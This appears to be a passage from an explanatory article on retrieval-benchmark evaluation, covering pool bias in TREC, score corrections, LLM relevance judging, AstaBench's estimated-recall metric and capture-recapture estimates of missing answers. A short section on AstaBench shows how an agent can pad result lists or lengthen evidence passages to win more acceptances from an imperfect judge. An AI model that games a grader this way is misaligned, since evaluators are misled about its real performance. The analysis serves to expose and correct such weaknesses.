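3. Assessors judged every document in the pool as relevant or not relevant. They made 86,830 judgments and found 4,728 relevant documents.
4. Every document outside the pool counted as irrelevant.

The assessors read about 0.3% of the collection for an average topic. Pooling relies on the belief that the top documents from many good and varied systems include most of the relevant ones.

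### Why a system outside the pool loses more

Suppose a topic has 12 relevant documents. Systems A, B and C each return ten documents, six of them relevant, so they have equal precision and recall. Only A and B contribute to the pool. They both found the same four relevant documents, and each found two more, so the gold list has eight documents. C found four of those eight, but no assessor saw its other two relevant documents.

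| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores of all three | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Measured, A and B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Measured, C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A and B have a listed share of 1, because assessors judged everything they returned. Their precision is right but their recall is too high, as with the agent with 60 hits in the worked example. C's listed share is 4/6, which happens to equal the list's recall of 8/12, so C's recall is right but its precision is too low. This disadvantage for systems outside the pool is called pool bias. It affects any gold list that benchmark makers compile from the answers of particular agents.

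### Zobel's leave-out test

We can't know what future systems will find, so Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested the TREC collections by treating each pooled system as if it were new. He scored a run against the full list of relevant documents, removed those that only this run had contributed, and scored it again. The difference shows how much lower the run's score would have been if it had not been in the pool.

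In the example, removing A's two unique documents leaves a list of six, of which A found four. Its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.40. In a real pool the loss is usually much smaller, because dozens of other runs find most of the same documents. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, report that Zobel found average changes of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3.

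Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably not been found. Both can be true if the missing documents affect all systems about equally. A TREC summary of his work and of an earlier study reports that the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics.

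The test is weaker when one participant submits several similar runs, because each run then has few unique documents even if the method behind the runs is unusual. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a stricter version that removes every relevant document contributed only by that participant's runs. On this version, the average change in score was 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for a web collection from TREC-9. Scores change by about as much when different people judge the documents, so researchers treated these differences as noise. Two cross-language collections had average changes of 6.3% and 8.0%, which are too large to treat as noise.

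One system can also lose a lot when the average loss is small. Buckley and colleagues found such a case in AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news articles. The pool contained the top 55 documents for each topic from each of 50 runs. One run used queries built from documents already known to be relevant to the same topics in an older collection, with up to 250 terms per topic. This run scored only slightly better than the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool were relevant and had not been contributed by any other run.

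The loss was measured in mean average precision (MAP). Average precision for one topic is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, with zero for each relevant document the system missed. MAP is the mean of these scores over all topics. Without its unique documents, the run's MAP would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of about 23%. The next largest loss was 12%, and all the others were 8% or less.

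Most of the other systems ranked documents containing the words of the topic's title first. In a large collection, there are enough of these documents to fill the pool and crowd out relevant ones that use different words, so the omissions are far from random. Annotators who compile a gold list by typing the question's words into a search engine risk the same bias, and the web is vastly larger than AQUAINT.

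### Re-judging TREC-8 with neural retrievers

Neural retrieval models can match texts that share few words, so some researchers suspected that evaluating them on the old collections would be unfair. Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8, a collection built more than twenty years earlier. They produced three runs with neural models and two with BM25, a standard keyword method. They pooled the top 50 documents from these runs and from 52 of the original submissions that had not contributed to the first pool.

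This gave 3,842 previously unjudged documents. New assessors first reviewed the old judgments to see how the original assessor had understood the topic, then judged the documents without knowing which systems had retrieved them. Only 158 (4%) were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics gained none. The gold list grew by about 3%.

Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs against both the old and the extended list and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for precision in the top ten. The 134 runs form 8,911 pairs, so a tau of 0.9933 means only about 30 pairs switched order.

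The scores fell slightly. The best run's MAP went from 0.4692 to 0.4587, and the MAP of monoBERT, one of the neural models, went from 0.2728 to 0.2721. No run found more of the 158 new relevant documents than monoBERT, which found 23. Each system therefore gained a few hits but many more misses. This agrees with Zobel's conclusion that the old recall figures were too high.

Results on individual topics were less stable. Topic 432 had 28 known relevant documents and gained four more. Most automatic runs scored near zero on that topic, so monoBERT rose 53 places even though its average precision only increased from 0.0022 to 0.0188. A benchmark with few questions is less likely to average out such jumps.

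The neural models were also a fairly weak test of the old collection. Voorhees and colleagues had trained them on other data and did not tune them for TREC-8, and two of the three scored below plain BM25. A stronger model might have found more relevant documents that had not been judged. The study is good evidence that TREC-8 was fair to these runs, and they limit their claim to TREC-8 and collections built in a similar way.

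### Documents that no contributing system retrieved

A leave-out test can only remove documents that are on the list. If every contributing system missed a document, no comparison between those systems can reveal it. Voorhees and colleagues warn that although the problems such tests find are real, the tests can miss others, which they call "unknown unknowns".

Thirteen of the original TREC-8 submissions were manual runs, in which people had some part in the search, from small changes to the query to repeated searching and judging. These runs alone contributed 1,131 relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents from the list and tried to recover them with the new neural runs and the automatic runs left out of the first pool, but recovered fewer than 100.

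Without the manual runs, the list would have lacked more than a fifth of its relevant documents, and a leave-out test on the automatic runs couldn't have detected the gap. Yet using the reduced list hardly changed the ranking of the runs (a tau of 0.9818 for MAP). The automatic runs had not found the missing documents in their top 100, and the manual runs were good enough to stay ahead without them. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

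Voorhees and colleagues also consider a hypothetical "magical" run that the collection would score unfairly. On many topics, it would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones. They think this is unlikely, but say that only judging every document for every topic could rule it out. Their argument is less reassuring for search agents scored by F1, which ignores rank, so an unlisted answer lowers precision by the same amount wherever it appears in the list.

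### Adding back the average loss

If a new system loses points because it was outside the pool, the loss can be estimated and added back to its score. *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias* (Webber and Park, 2009) discusses two ways to estimate it. The simpler one runs leave-out tests on the old systems and adds their average loss to every new system's score.

In the small example, A and B each lose 0.20 in precision when left out, so the correction is 0.20. The table shows this correction applied to C and to two other new systems, D and E, which also return ten documents each, six of them relevant. D searches very differently from A and B, while E is nearly a copy of A.

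| New system | Relevant finds on the list | Measured precision | Corrected precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 2 of 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | 6 of 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The correction is right for C because C overlaps with the pool about as much as A and B overlap with each other. It is too small for D and too large for E. Webber and Park call the assumption that a new system resembles the old ones "problematic". The unusual AQUAINT run is an example, since its loss was far larger than that of most other runs.

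Webber and Park propose measuring each new system's own loss instead. Assessors judge every document that any system, old or new, returns for a common set of topics. The new system's loss on those topics is then used to correct its scores on the rest. If D loses 0.40 on the common topics, its correction is 0.40, whatever A and B lose. In experiments on TREC data, this markedly reduced the error even with relatively few common topics, and adding more reduced it further.

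A benchmark like WideSearch could use the same method by having experts check every returned answer that isn't on the gold list for, say, 40 of its 200 questions. The correction applies to an agent's average score. It could be badly wrong for any single question, because the gaps in the gold list vary so much between questions. It also can't account for answers that no agent returned.

Random sampling is another way to reduce the bias. In *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Li and Kanoulas (2017) give documents that good systems rank highly a better chance of selection for judging. Each relevant document in the sample then counts as one divided by its chance of selection, so a document with a one in five chance counts as five. These estimates can be right on average even for new systems. But every relevant document that affects a score must have some chance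 of selection (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016, *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*), and documents outside the set being sampled have none.

### Judging every new document with a language model

These corrections save human labour, but language models have made judging so cheap that it is often possible to judge every document the systems return. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of documents returned by a few systems. When a new system is added, GPT-4.1 judges only the documents that no earlier system returned, and all the old judgments are reused.

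They tested this on four benchmarks with 11 retrieval systems, scored mainly by nDCG@10. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives credit for each relevant document, with less credit further down the ranking. A relevant document at rank r usually adds 1/log₂(1 + r), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. Partly relevant documents can add less. nDCG divides the total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1, and "@10" means only the top ten documents count.

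Suppose a system's top three documents are the only relevant ones. If the document at rank 2 is unjudged, the system's DCG is 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, so its nDCG is 0.92 instead of 1.

To measure pool bias, Nelson and colleagues left out one family of systems at a time, treated the documents that only that family had contributed as irrelevant, and ranked the systems again. There were five families of embedding models and one for keyword search. Leaving out single systems would have understated the bias, since each embedding model appeared both alone and in combination with keyword search.

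| Benchmark | Largest loss in nDCG@10 | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (biomedical research) | 0.055 | 10 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 0.033 | 8 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 0.012 | 1 |
| Natural Questions | 0.008 | 0 |

Judging the new documents removed all 19 ranking errors. It was bound to, because an error was defined as any difference from the ranking under the full set of judgments. The useful finding is the size of the bias. A loss of 0.055 is enough to change which system a developer would choose, and it occurred among ordinary retrieval systems.

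The accuracy of the restored ranking depends on the judge. Nelson and colleagues compared it with rankings based on published human judgments. By nDCG@10, the rankings agreed on the order of 191 of 220 pairs of systems, with the lowest agreement on TREC-COVID (43 of 55). They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudge the whole TREC-COVID pool. Its grades differed from GPT-4.1's for 27% of the documents, but the two models' judgments still put 89% of the system pairs in the same order.

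The method doesn't correct recall, because judging everything the systems returned still leaves out the relevant documents they all missed. On TREC-COVID, recall in the top 100 was on average 2.6 times as high against the pooled model judgments as against the human ones. Nelson and colleagues say this is because the human judgments contain far more relevant documents than the 11 systems' pool could cover. Their figure of about 1,327 relevant documents per query seems to include documents the experts rejected, since it equals the total number of judgments divided by the number of queries.

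Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to judging retrieved documents. Researchers compared 62 configurations of an internal news search tool at JPMorganChase over four weeks. The results overlapped so much that the researchers needed 766,350 judgments instead of nearly 3.8 million, and they paid about $800 for them.

### 29,824 missing chunks

TREC-8 had unusually thorough judgments. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined collections with far fewer, including parts of MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two sets of search questions widely used to test retrieval. The original annotators had marked 6,976 chunks (short passages of text) as relevant. Ban and colleagues gathered candidates from 25 retrieval systems and found another 29,824 relevant chunks, more than four times the original number.

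Their labelling method has two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 debate whether each candidate chunk is relevant. One starts from the position that it is, and the other that it is not. If they agree within two rounds, their verdict becomes the label. Otherwise, a person decides, with access to both sides' arguments. In a test on 700 pairs of questions and chunks, people decided only 3.5% of cases. The debate's own labels had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, which is the average of its accuracy on relevant and on irrelevant chunks.

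Some of the 29,824 are probably wrong, because irrelevant candidates outnumber relevant ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are relevant and the method wrongly accepts 2% of the other 900. The list would then contain 18 wrong entries and at most 100 right ones. But errors on this scale can't account for most of a fourfold increase.

If all the new labels are right, the original lists had a recall of at most 6,976/36,800, or 0.19. Gold lists of answers aren't necessarily this incomplete. Ban and colleagues count a chunk as relevant if it supports an answer already known for the question, so the missing chunks are further evidence for known answers, and a popular fact may appear in dozens of them. Still, when Ban and colleagues scored the 25 systems again, they found that the gaps had distorted the ranking.

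TREC-8's list grew by 3% when it was re-examined, while these lists grew by 428%, and the difference is largely due to how much the original annotators had judged. The reassuring result for TREC-8 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a gold list that a few people compiled, unless someone has searched for omissions just as thoroughly.

### What to recompute when a gold list grows

A benchmark maker can apply incremental judging to search agents by pooling their complete answers instead of their top 100 documents. Someone then checks each item missing from the gold list against the question and adds the valid ones. The checks have to cover every agent in the comparison. If they cover only one, that agent's precision becomes correct while the other agents' unchecked valid items still count as errors.

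The earlier scores also have to change. When assessors add C's two relevant documents to the list of eight in the small example, A, B and C all get a precision, recall and F1 of 0.60. If the leaderboard kept A's old F1 of 0.67 beside C's new 0.60, C would still look worse than A.

Nelson and colleagues explain how growing a pool affects each metric when the old verdicts stay fixed. Precision doesn't change for a system whose results assessors have already judged in full. Recall, average precision and nDCG can change, but for any one question each changes by the same factor for all such systems, so the systems stay in the same order. Their order can reverse when scores are averaged over many questions, because the factor differs between questions. In their tests, which added systems to each benchmark in 500 random orders, this happened only to pairs of systems less than 0.001 apart in nDCG@10.

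F1 doesn't have this protection even on a single question. Because measured F1 is 2h/(A + G), a longer list lowers the score of an agent with few answers by a larger factor. Suppose that a third agent finds four valid answers missing from a list of 12, and that neither of the two agents below had returned any of them:

| | Answers returned | Hits | F1, list of 12 | F1, list of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
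| Cautious agent | 10 | 8 | 0.727 | 0.615 |
| Thorough agent | 13 | 9 | 0.720 | 0.621 |

The thorough agent moves ahead even though neither agent's answers have changed. Maintainers of benchmarks that rank by F1 therefore need to store every agent's full answers so that they can rescore them all, and to publish each score with the version of the gold list used to compute it. They should also record which extra answers they rejected, so that they don't have to judge them again when another agent returns them.

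Once the gold list includes every valid extra answer the agents found, each agent's precision is correct, provided that the verdicts are right. Measured recall then ranks the agents correctly on each question, but it is still too high if the list lacks answers that every agent missed. To correct it, the benchmark maker would need to estimate how many such answers there are.

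## AstaBench: recall against an estimated number of answers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had to make such an estimate when it built PaperFindingBench, a benchmark for finding scientific papers. The benchmark is part of *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for research agents, and has 333 search queries. Of these, 48 ask for a single paper that the user already has in mind ("the alpha-geometry paper"), and 43 ask for a set defined by bibliographic data, such as papers from one conference that cite a certain article. Both kinds get an ordinary F1, because the first has only one correct paper and a program can compute the full answer to the second from a database.

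The other 242 queries describe what the papers should be about and have no complete list of answers. For these, a language model judges whether each paper the agent returns is relevant, and the scorer divides the number of relevant papers by an estimated total.

### Scoring without a gold list

For each of the 242 queries, scoring works as follows:

1. A language model turns the query into a weighted set of relevance criteria. People reviewed these for a fifth of the queries and made mostly minimal corrections.
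2. The agent returns a ranked list of papers, with passages of text as evidence for each.
3. A judge model checks the passages against each criterion.
4. To estimate the total, Bragg and colleagues ran several versions of Ai2's own search agent, Asta Paper Finder, with a very lenient threshold. They took the union of the results and multiplied its size by a factor of 2 to 10. Smaller unions got a larger factor because they are less reliable.
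5. If the estimate is k, recall is the number of relevant papers among the agent's first k results, divided by k.
6. The score is the harmonic mean of this recall and nDCG, which is higher when relevant papers rank above irrelevant ones.

Bragg and colleagues considered counting the relevant papers, but a count has no upper limit and is hard to combine with AstaBench's other scores. Dividing the count by k and ignoring everything after the first k results keeps recall between 0 and 1. They also say the cutoff discourages agents from submitting junk, and that recall and nDCG together make precision "mostly redundant".

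This method removes the penalty for valid extras, because a relevant paper counts if the judge accepts it, even if no annotator or earlier system had found it. It also removes the kind of pool bias seen in TREC, since the union is used only to estimate the number of answers, not to determine which papers are correct. That number stays fixed when a new agent finds new papers, so older agents don't need to be rescored.

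But dropping precision lets an agent pad its results, because irrelevant papers at the bottom of a ranking don't lower nDCG under the standard formula. If k is 200, an agent that returns 20 relevant papers and nothing else gets the same score as one that adds 80 irrelevant papers after them, although the first has a precision of 1.0 and the second 0.2. The cutoff only discourages lists longer than k, so a high estimate leaves room for many irrelevant papers.

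### What the factor assumes about the union

Choosing a factor amounts to guessing the union's recall. If every paper in the union is relevant, a factor of 2 means the union holds half of the relevant papers, and a factor of 10 means it holds a tenth. Because the threshold was lenient, some papers in the union are probably irrelevant, which raises the estimate.

Bragg and colleagues intend the result as an upper bound that allows for undiscovered papers. They don't report a test of the factor where they describe the metric. They could test it roughly with data they already have, because many of the queries come with a few papers known to be good matches. The share of those papers that the lenient runs found would be an estimate of the union's recall, though probably too high, since known papers tend to be easier to find.

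If the estimate k is higher than the true number of answers N, even a perfect agent scores below 1. Its nDCG is 1 and its recall is N/k, so its score is 2(N/k)/(1 + N/k). This is the same formula as the F1 ceiling for an incomplete gold list, with N/k in place of g. If the estimate is twice the true number, the perfect agent scores 0.667, the same as it would against a gold list missing half of the answers, but here it loses points on recall instead of precision.

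The estimate could lower scores most on narrow queries. The benchmark deliberately includes some queries that Bragg and colleagues assume have only a handful of relevant papers. Suppose a query has ten relevant papers, the lenient runs find exactly those ten, and the size of this small union is multiplied by the maximum factor of 10. The estimate is then 100, and a perfect agent scores 0.18. On a broader topic with 100 relevant papers, a union of 50 and a factor of 2 would give the same estimate, and a perfect agent would score 1. These pairings of union size and factor are hypothetical, because the paper gives the range of the factor but not the rule for choosing it.

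The choice of queries makes the total even harder to estimate. Bragg and colleagues looked for queries on which Paper Finder had returned few or no perfectly relevant papers even though some existed. They used versions of the same system to estimate how many perfectly relevant papers there were. For these queries, the size of the union may be a poor estimate of the true total.

Paper Finder had the highest score in the original results, 39.7 out of 100, and Bragg and colleagues conclude that paper finding is far from "solved". *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports a later leaderboard snapshot in which the best agent scores 0.501 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a newer Paper Finder configuration scores 0.433. Part of the gap between these scores and 1 may come from overestimating the number of answers, but the scores don't show how much.

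### How an error common to all agents can reverse a ranking

Every agent's recall on a query has the same denominator, so one might expect a wrong estimate to lower or raise all the scores without changing their order. But the harmonic mean can change the order. Suppose that the lenient runs found four papers for a query and the factor was 5, for an estimate of 20. Agent X returned six relevant papers, mostly near the top, and agent Y returned eight, but placed them lower:

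| | nDCG | Recall if the total is 20 | Score | Recall if the total is 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Agent Y | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

With the estimate of 20, Y leads. If the true number is 10, both recall values double and X leads. At 20, recall is the lower of the two numbers for both agents, so it dominates the harmonic mean, and Y has more of it. At 10, Y's weak point is its ordering, so the extra recall helps it less. (The last two columns count every relevant paper the agents found. Moving the cutoff to rank ten as well would probably hurt Y more, because its relevant papers are further down.)

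The two agents tie when the estimate is about 13, a third above the true number. The method's factor can vary fivefold, so an error of one third is small by comparison.

Averaging over queries can reverse a ranking even without nDCG. Suppose one agent has a true recall of 0.8 on one query and 0.4 on another, while a second agent has 0.4 and 0.9. The second agent has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60. If the estimated number of answers is right for the first query but twice the true number for the second, the second agent's average falls to 0.425 and the first agent's to 0.50. The ranking reverses because overestimating a query's total gives that query less weight in the average.

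With little extra work, a benchmark maker could publish recall, nDCG and the estimated number of answers for each query. Anyone could then halve or double the estimates and see whether the ranking of the leading agents changes.

### A judge that reads only the agent's evidence

Bragg and colleagues don't give the judge the full papers, because they want to test retrieval rather than the judge's ability to read long documents. The judge therefore depends on the passages the agent supplies. If the agent chooses a bad passage from a relevant paper, the judge can mark the paper as irrelevant, which lowers the score much as a matching failure does.

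Borthwick used a program to evolve search agents for this benchmark. In one early run, longer evidence raised the score, and the average length grew to 1,257 characters per paper. A tenth of the papers had about 4,700 characters or more. After he limited evidence to 2,500 characters, the average in the next comparable run was 840. He notes that the judge never checks whether a quoted passage exists, so he required his agents to copy passages word for word from the corpus.

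Scores also depend on how well the task instructions explain the judge's criteria. In *AstaBench* (2025), Ai2's post launching the suite, Paper Finder scored more than twice as high as its closest rival. Two months later Ai2 changed the instructions to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly, and the general-purpose agents improved, so some of the original gap had come from the instructions. In the updated results, Paper Finder scored 39.7, about 1.5 times the 26.4 scored by the best general-purpose agent, which ran on GPT-5.

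When the judge wrongly accepts some irrelevant papers, an agent can raise its score by returning a longer list. Suppose the estimated number of answers is 200 and an agent returns 30 papers, all relevant. Its recall is 0.15 and its score is 0.26. If it adds 170 irrelevant papers and the judge accepts a tenth of them, recall rises to 0.235. nDCG falls only to about 0.95 if the accepted papers are spread evenly among the additions, so the score rises to 0.38. An F1 score that used precision from the same judge would fall from 0.26 to 0.235, because 153 of the 200 returned papers would count as errors.

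The judge also adds some random error. Rasyn (2026), the developer of a competing agent called IRIS, reports scores between 0.228 and 0.249 in repeated runs on the validation set's topical queries, while scores on the other two kinds of query stayed stable. Rasyn attributes the spread to the judge, though its published runs also differ in configuration. It calls IRIS's overall score of 0.382 a tie with Paper Finder's 0.380, which seems right.

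IRIS selects papers using the benchmark's own judging prompt, which is a sensible way to raise the score but also makes the agent more likely to return papers that the judge accepts by mistake. Changing the judge is one way to look for such effects. Borthwick used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge during training, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of the official judge, GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement). His best agent scored 0.510 with Luna and 0.501 with GPT-4o, so the choice between these two judges made little difference for that agent. However, both judges could share the same mistakes, and neither comparison tests the estimated totals.

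### Measures that don't need the total

Some measures don't need this estimate. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) compares measures that use the number of relevant documents with measures that don't. It covers systems that retrieve the top K documents for a query and pass them to a language model, which writes a response.

The comparison required queries with a known number of relevant documents, so the researchers built some from arXiv abstracts and three question-answering datasets. Each query had 2 to 15 relevant documents among at most 100 candidates. Four small embedding models ranked the candidates. GPT-4o-mini then wrote one response from the top K documents and an "ideal" response from all the relevant ones, and graded from 1 to 5 how much of the ideal response's information the top-K response contained. The researchers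 graded 96 of the responses themselves and agreed with GPT-4o-mini nearly as well as with one another.

They then calculated how closely each of four measures tracked the grades:

- F, a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, using the true total
- The same F with an estimated total, namely the number of relevant documents in the top 2K
- nDCG
- A new measure, T = (1 − α) × (relevant documents in the top K) − α × (share of the top K that is irrelevant)

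The weight α is between 0 and 1. Dividing the first count by the true total would make T a weighted average of precision and recall, minus a constant. Schwartz and colleagues removed the unknown total from that average.

T predicted the grades about as well as F. It was better on most of the arXiv data and on HotpotQA when the documents were single sentences, worse on MS MARCO, and about the same elsewhere. nDCG was usually worse than both, except on arXiv when K was much larger than the number of relevant documents. None of the measures predicted the grades very strongly. The best rank correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across datasets, models and values of K.

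Surprisingly, when K was large compared with the number of relevant documents, F calculated with the estimated total sometimes predicted the grades better than F calculated with the true total. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that relevant documents near the top contribute more to the response, so leaving out lower-ranked ones does no harm.

The comparison somewhat favors F and T. For each slice of the data, Schwartz and colleagues tried 702 values of α and kept the one with the highest correlation, whereas nDCG had no weight to tune. A developer without graded responses would have to choose α some other way, and the choice can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system returns 10 documents, six of them relevant, and another returns 20, seven of them relevant. With α = 0.5, T is 2.80 for the first and 3.18 for the second, but with α = 0.9, it is 0.24 for the first and 0.12 for the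 second. The "known" totals may also be too low for MS MARCO and Natural Questions, where Ban and colleagues found many relevant passages that the annotators hadn't marked.

The results are useful for developers who want good written responses, but they don't easily apply to exhaustive search. A written response can be complete without every relevant document, because several documents may contain the same information, but a user who asks for all papers on a topic wants each one.

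T also has no upper limit, so in an average over queries, one topic with 100 relevant papers could outweigh many topics with five. Bragg and colleagues rejected a plain count for this reason.

Estimating the total from each agent's own results would be worse for comparing agents. Suppose one agent has 10 relevant papers in its top 20 results and none in the next 20, while another has 12 in its top 20 and 12 more in the next 20. The estimated totals are 10 and 24. Scored on its top 20, the first agent gets a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.67, while the second gets 0.50 and 0.55, although it found more relevant papers in both sets of 20. AstaBench avoids this by using the same total for all agents.

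Scores based on T can still be used to compare two agents on a single question. If the agents return equally long lists, the one that found more correct answers scores higher. But the scores don't show whether the better agent found half of the answers or a tenth. Measuring that requires an estimate of the total based on evidence, such as the overlap between separately compiled lists, instead of a fixed factor.

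## Multi-agent screening: estimating how much the list misses from overlapping finds

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a pond without draining it. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, describe a biologist who catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of her catch has marks. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, the seven make up about 40% of the pond, which puts the total at about 17. (In the example there are 18.)

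This method is called capture-recapture, and it also works on lists of answers. The gold list is the first catch, the agent's correct answers are the second, and the answers on both lists are the marked fish caught again.

### Estimating N from two lists

Let n1 be the number of answers on the gold list, n2 the number of correct answers the agent found, and m the number on both. The agent found a share m/n1 of the listed answers. If it found the same share of all true answers, then n2/N = m/n1, so N = n1 × n2/m. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, also give Chapman's version, which reduces its bias:

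N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The worked example had 100 true answers, 80 of them listed, and an agent with 60 correct finds. Suppose that someone has verified those 60 but doesn't know N:

| Answers in common | Estimated N | Rough 95% interval | Estimated gold-list recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 119.5 | 105 to 134 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 99.8 | 92 to 108 | 0.80 |
| 54 | 88.8 | 86 to 93 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 80.0 | 80 to 80 | 1.00 |

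(The intervals use the variance formula in Doerfler and colleagues and stop at the number of answers already known.)

The true gold-list recall is 0.80 in every row, but the estimate is correct only in the second, where the agent found the same share of the missing answers as of the listed ones. In the last two rows, the agent tends to miss what the annotators missed, so the incomplete list looks nearly or fully complete. The interval also narrows as the agent and annotators miss more of the same answers. With 60 answers in common, its width is zero, although 20 answers are missing from the list.

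Errors in the counts also change the estimate. If all 75 of the agent's answers had gone into the formula unverified, with 48 in common, N would be 124.6. If the scorer had missed three of the 48 matches because of different spellings, N would be 106.4. The method also assumes a closed population. An agent that runs a year after the annotators may find answers that didn't exist when they searched, which would make the original list look less complete than it was.

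### Why an agent can't correct its own recall

It's tempting to divide the agent's 60 correct answers by the estimated N and call the result its true recall. With the uncorrected formula, this gives:

n2/N = n2 × m/(n1 × n2) = m/n1

That is the agent's measured recall, which the benchmark had already reported. The agent and the list share 54 answers, so it is 54/80 = 0.675, while the true recall is 0.60. Chapman's version differs only by a small correction.

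The estimated gold-list recall, n1/N, likewise simplifies to m/n2, the agent's listed share, q. The estimate therefore sets g equal to q, which is the random-omission assumption in another form.

Using a second agent would avoid the circularity. If the estimated total, N, comes from the gold list and agent A, then agent B's verified finds divided by N can differ from B's measured recall. But if A tends to miss the same items as the list, N will be too low and B's estimated recall too high.

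### Separating the easy answers from the hard ones

Some dependence comes from mixing easy and hard answers. In the earlier literature-search example, a topic had 40 well-known and 60 obscure papers. The reference list had 44 of the 100, the agent found 45, and 27 were in both sets. The uncorrected formula gives 44 × 45/27, or about 73 papers, far below the true total of 100.

Applying the formula to each group separately gives 32 × 30/24 = 40 well-known papers and 12 × 15/3 = 60 obscure ones, both correct. This works because, within each group, whether the agent finds a paper doesn't depend on whether the list includes it. A benchmark maker could split answers by citation count, language or number of web pages that mention them. The estimate for the obscure group is fragile because it depends on only three shared papers. Splitting also can't help with answers that neither search could reach.

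### Chang and Zhang's model of multi-agent screening

Comparing what each search found is more informative when there are more than two searches. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study systems in which several AI agents pass items to a human assessor, who is too expensive to judge everything. They ask what such a system could learn about its own errors even with unlimited data. The paper contains mathematical results and one hypothetical example, but no measured data.

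In their model, a fixed collection of items goes through k agents. A rule turns the agents' outputs into a pool, and the assessor judges only the pool. An item is relevant if the assessor would accept it. Three quantities describe the result:

- a is the share of the collection that goes into the pool.
- p is the share of the pool that the assessor accepts, which is the pool's precision.
- H is the share of the collection that is relevant but outside the pool.

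Recall is then ap/(ap + H), where H is unknown. In the hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a venue, and human experts accept 120 of them, so a is 0.2 and p is 0.6.

### Why agreement can reward a shared bias

Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Chang and Zhang model this by assuming that all the agents receive the same representation, Z, of each item, and that their outputs depend on the item's relevance only through Z. If η(Z) is the share of items with representation Z that are relevant, then no rule for combining the agents' outputs can have an error rate below the average of min{η(Z), 1 − η(Z)}.

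For example, suppose all the agents judge papers by their abstracts, and 70% of the papers with a certain kind of abstract are relevant. Any vote among the agents will be wrong on at least 30% of these papers, however many agents there are.

The second part of the result is that the outputs don't depend on η, so the agents would produce the same votes whether those papers were all relevant or all irrelevant. When the combined verdict depends only on Z, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, and no statistic computed from the votes can narrow that range. Some methods estimate each agent's error rate without labels, but they measure errors against whatever the agents have in common. They assume that this is the truth, and the votes can't test that assumption.

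Rating agents by how often they agree can penalize an agent for searching more widely. If four agents never open foreign-language registries and a fifth does, the fifth has the lowest agreement score, even when all its extra finds are correct. Selecting for agreement would then remove the only agent that could reveal the gap in the list.

### A lower limit on the number of missed items

The experts' verdicts give the precision of the pool but barely constrain recall. Recall could be anywhere from 120/920 (13%), if all 800 papers outside the pool are acceptable, to 100%, if none are.

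A record of who nominated each accepted paper narrows this range:

| Nominated by | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 30 for each reviewer, 90 in all |
| Exactly two reviewers | 6 for each pair, 18 in all |
| All three | 12 |

Set aside everything that reviewer 3 nominated. Reviewer 2 found 36 of the remaining acceptable papers, and reviewer 1 also found six of those, or one in six. Now assume positive dependence, meaning that a paper one reviewer found is at least as likely as any other to be found by the second. Then reviewer 1 found at most one in six of the papers that reviewer 2 missed. It found 30 of them, so there must be at least 180, of which both reviewers missed at least 150. The general formula is:

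missed ≥ (found only by the first × found only by the second)/found by both

Here the lower bound on missed papers is 30 × 30/6 = 150, so recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. Chang and Zhang allow comparisons between any two separate groups of agents, counting only papers that the remaining agents did not find, and use the largest result. For example, comparing reviewer 1 with the other two combined gives only 82.5 missed papers.

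Setting aside the papers that reviewer 3 found raises the estimated total of acceptable papers from 162 to at least 270. The lower figure is the two-list estimate from reviewers 1 and 2 alone, 54 × 54/18. Many of the papers that both of them found were easy ones that reviewer 3 also found, so the overlap is much smaller without them.

Positive dependence is a weaker assumption than independence. It holds, for example, if the same items are easier for every agent to find and the agents' finds are otherwise independent. This reasonably describes annotators and agents searching the same web.

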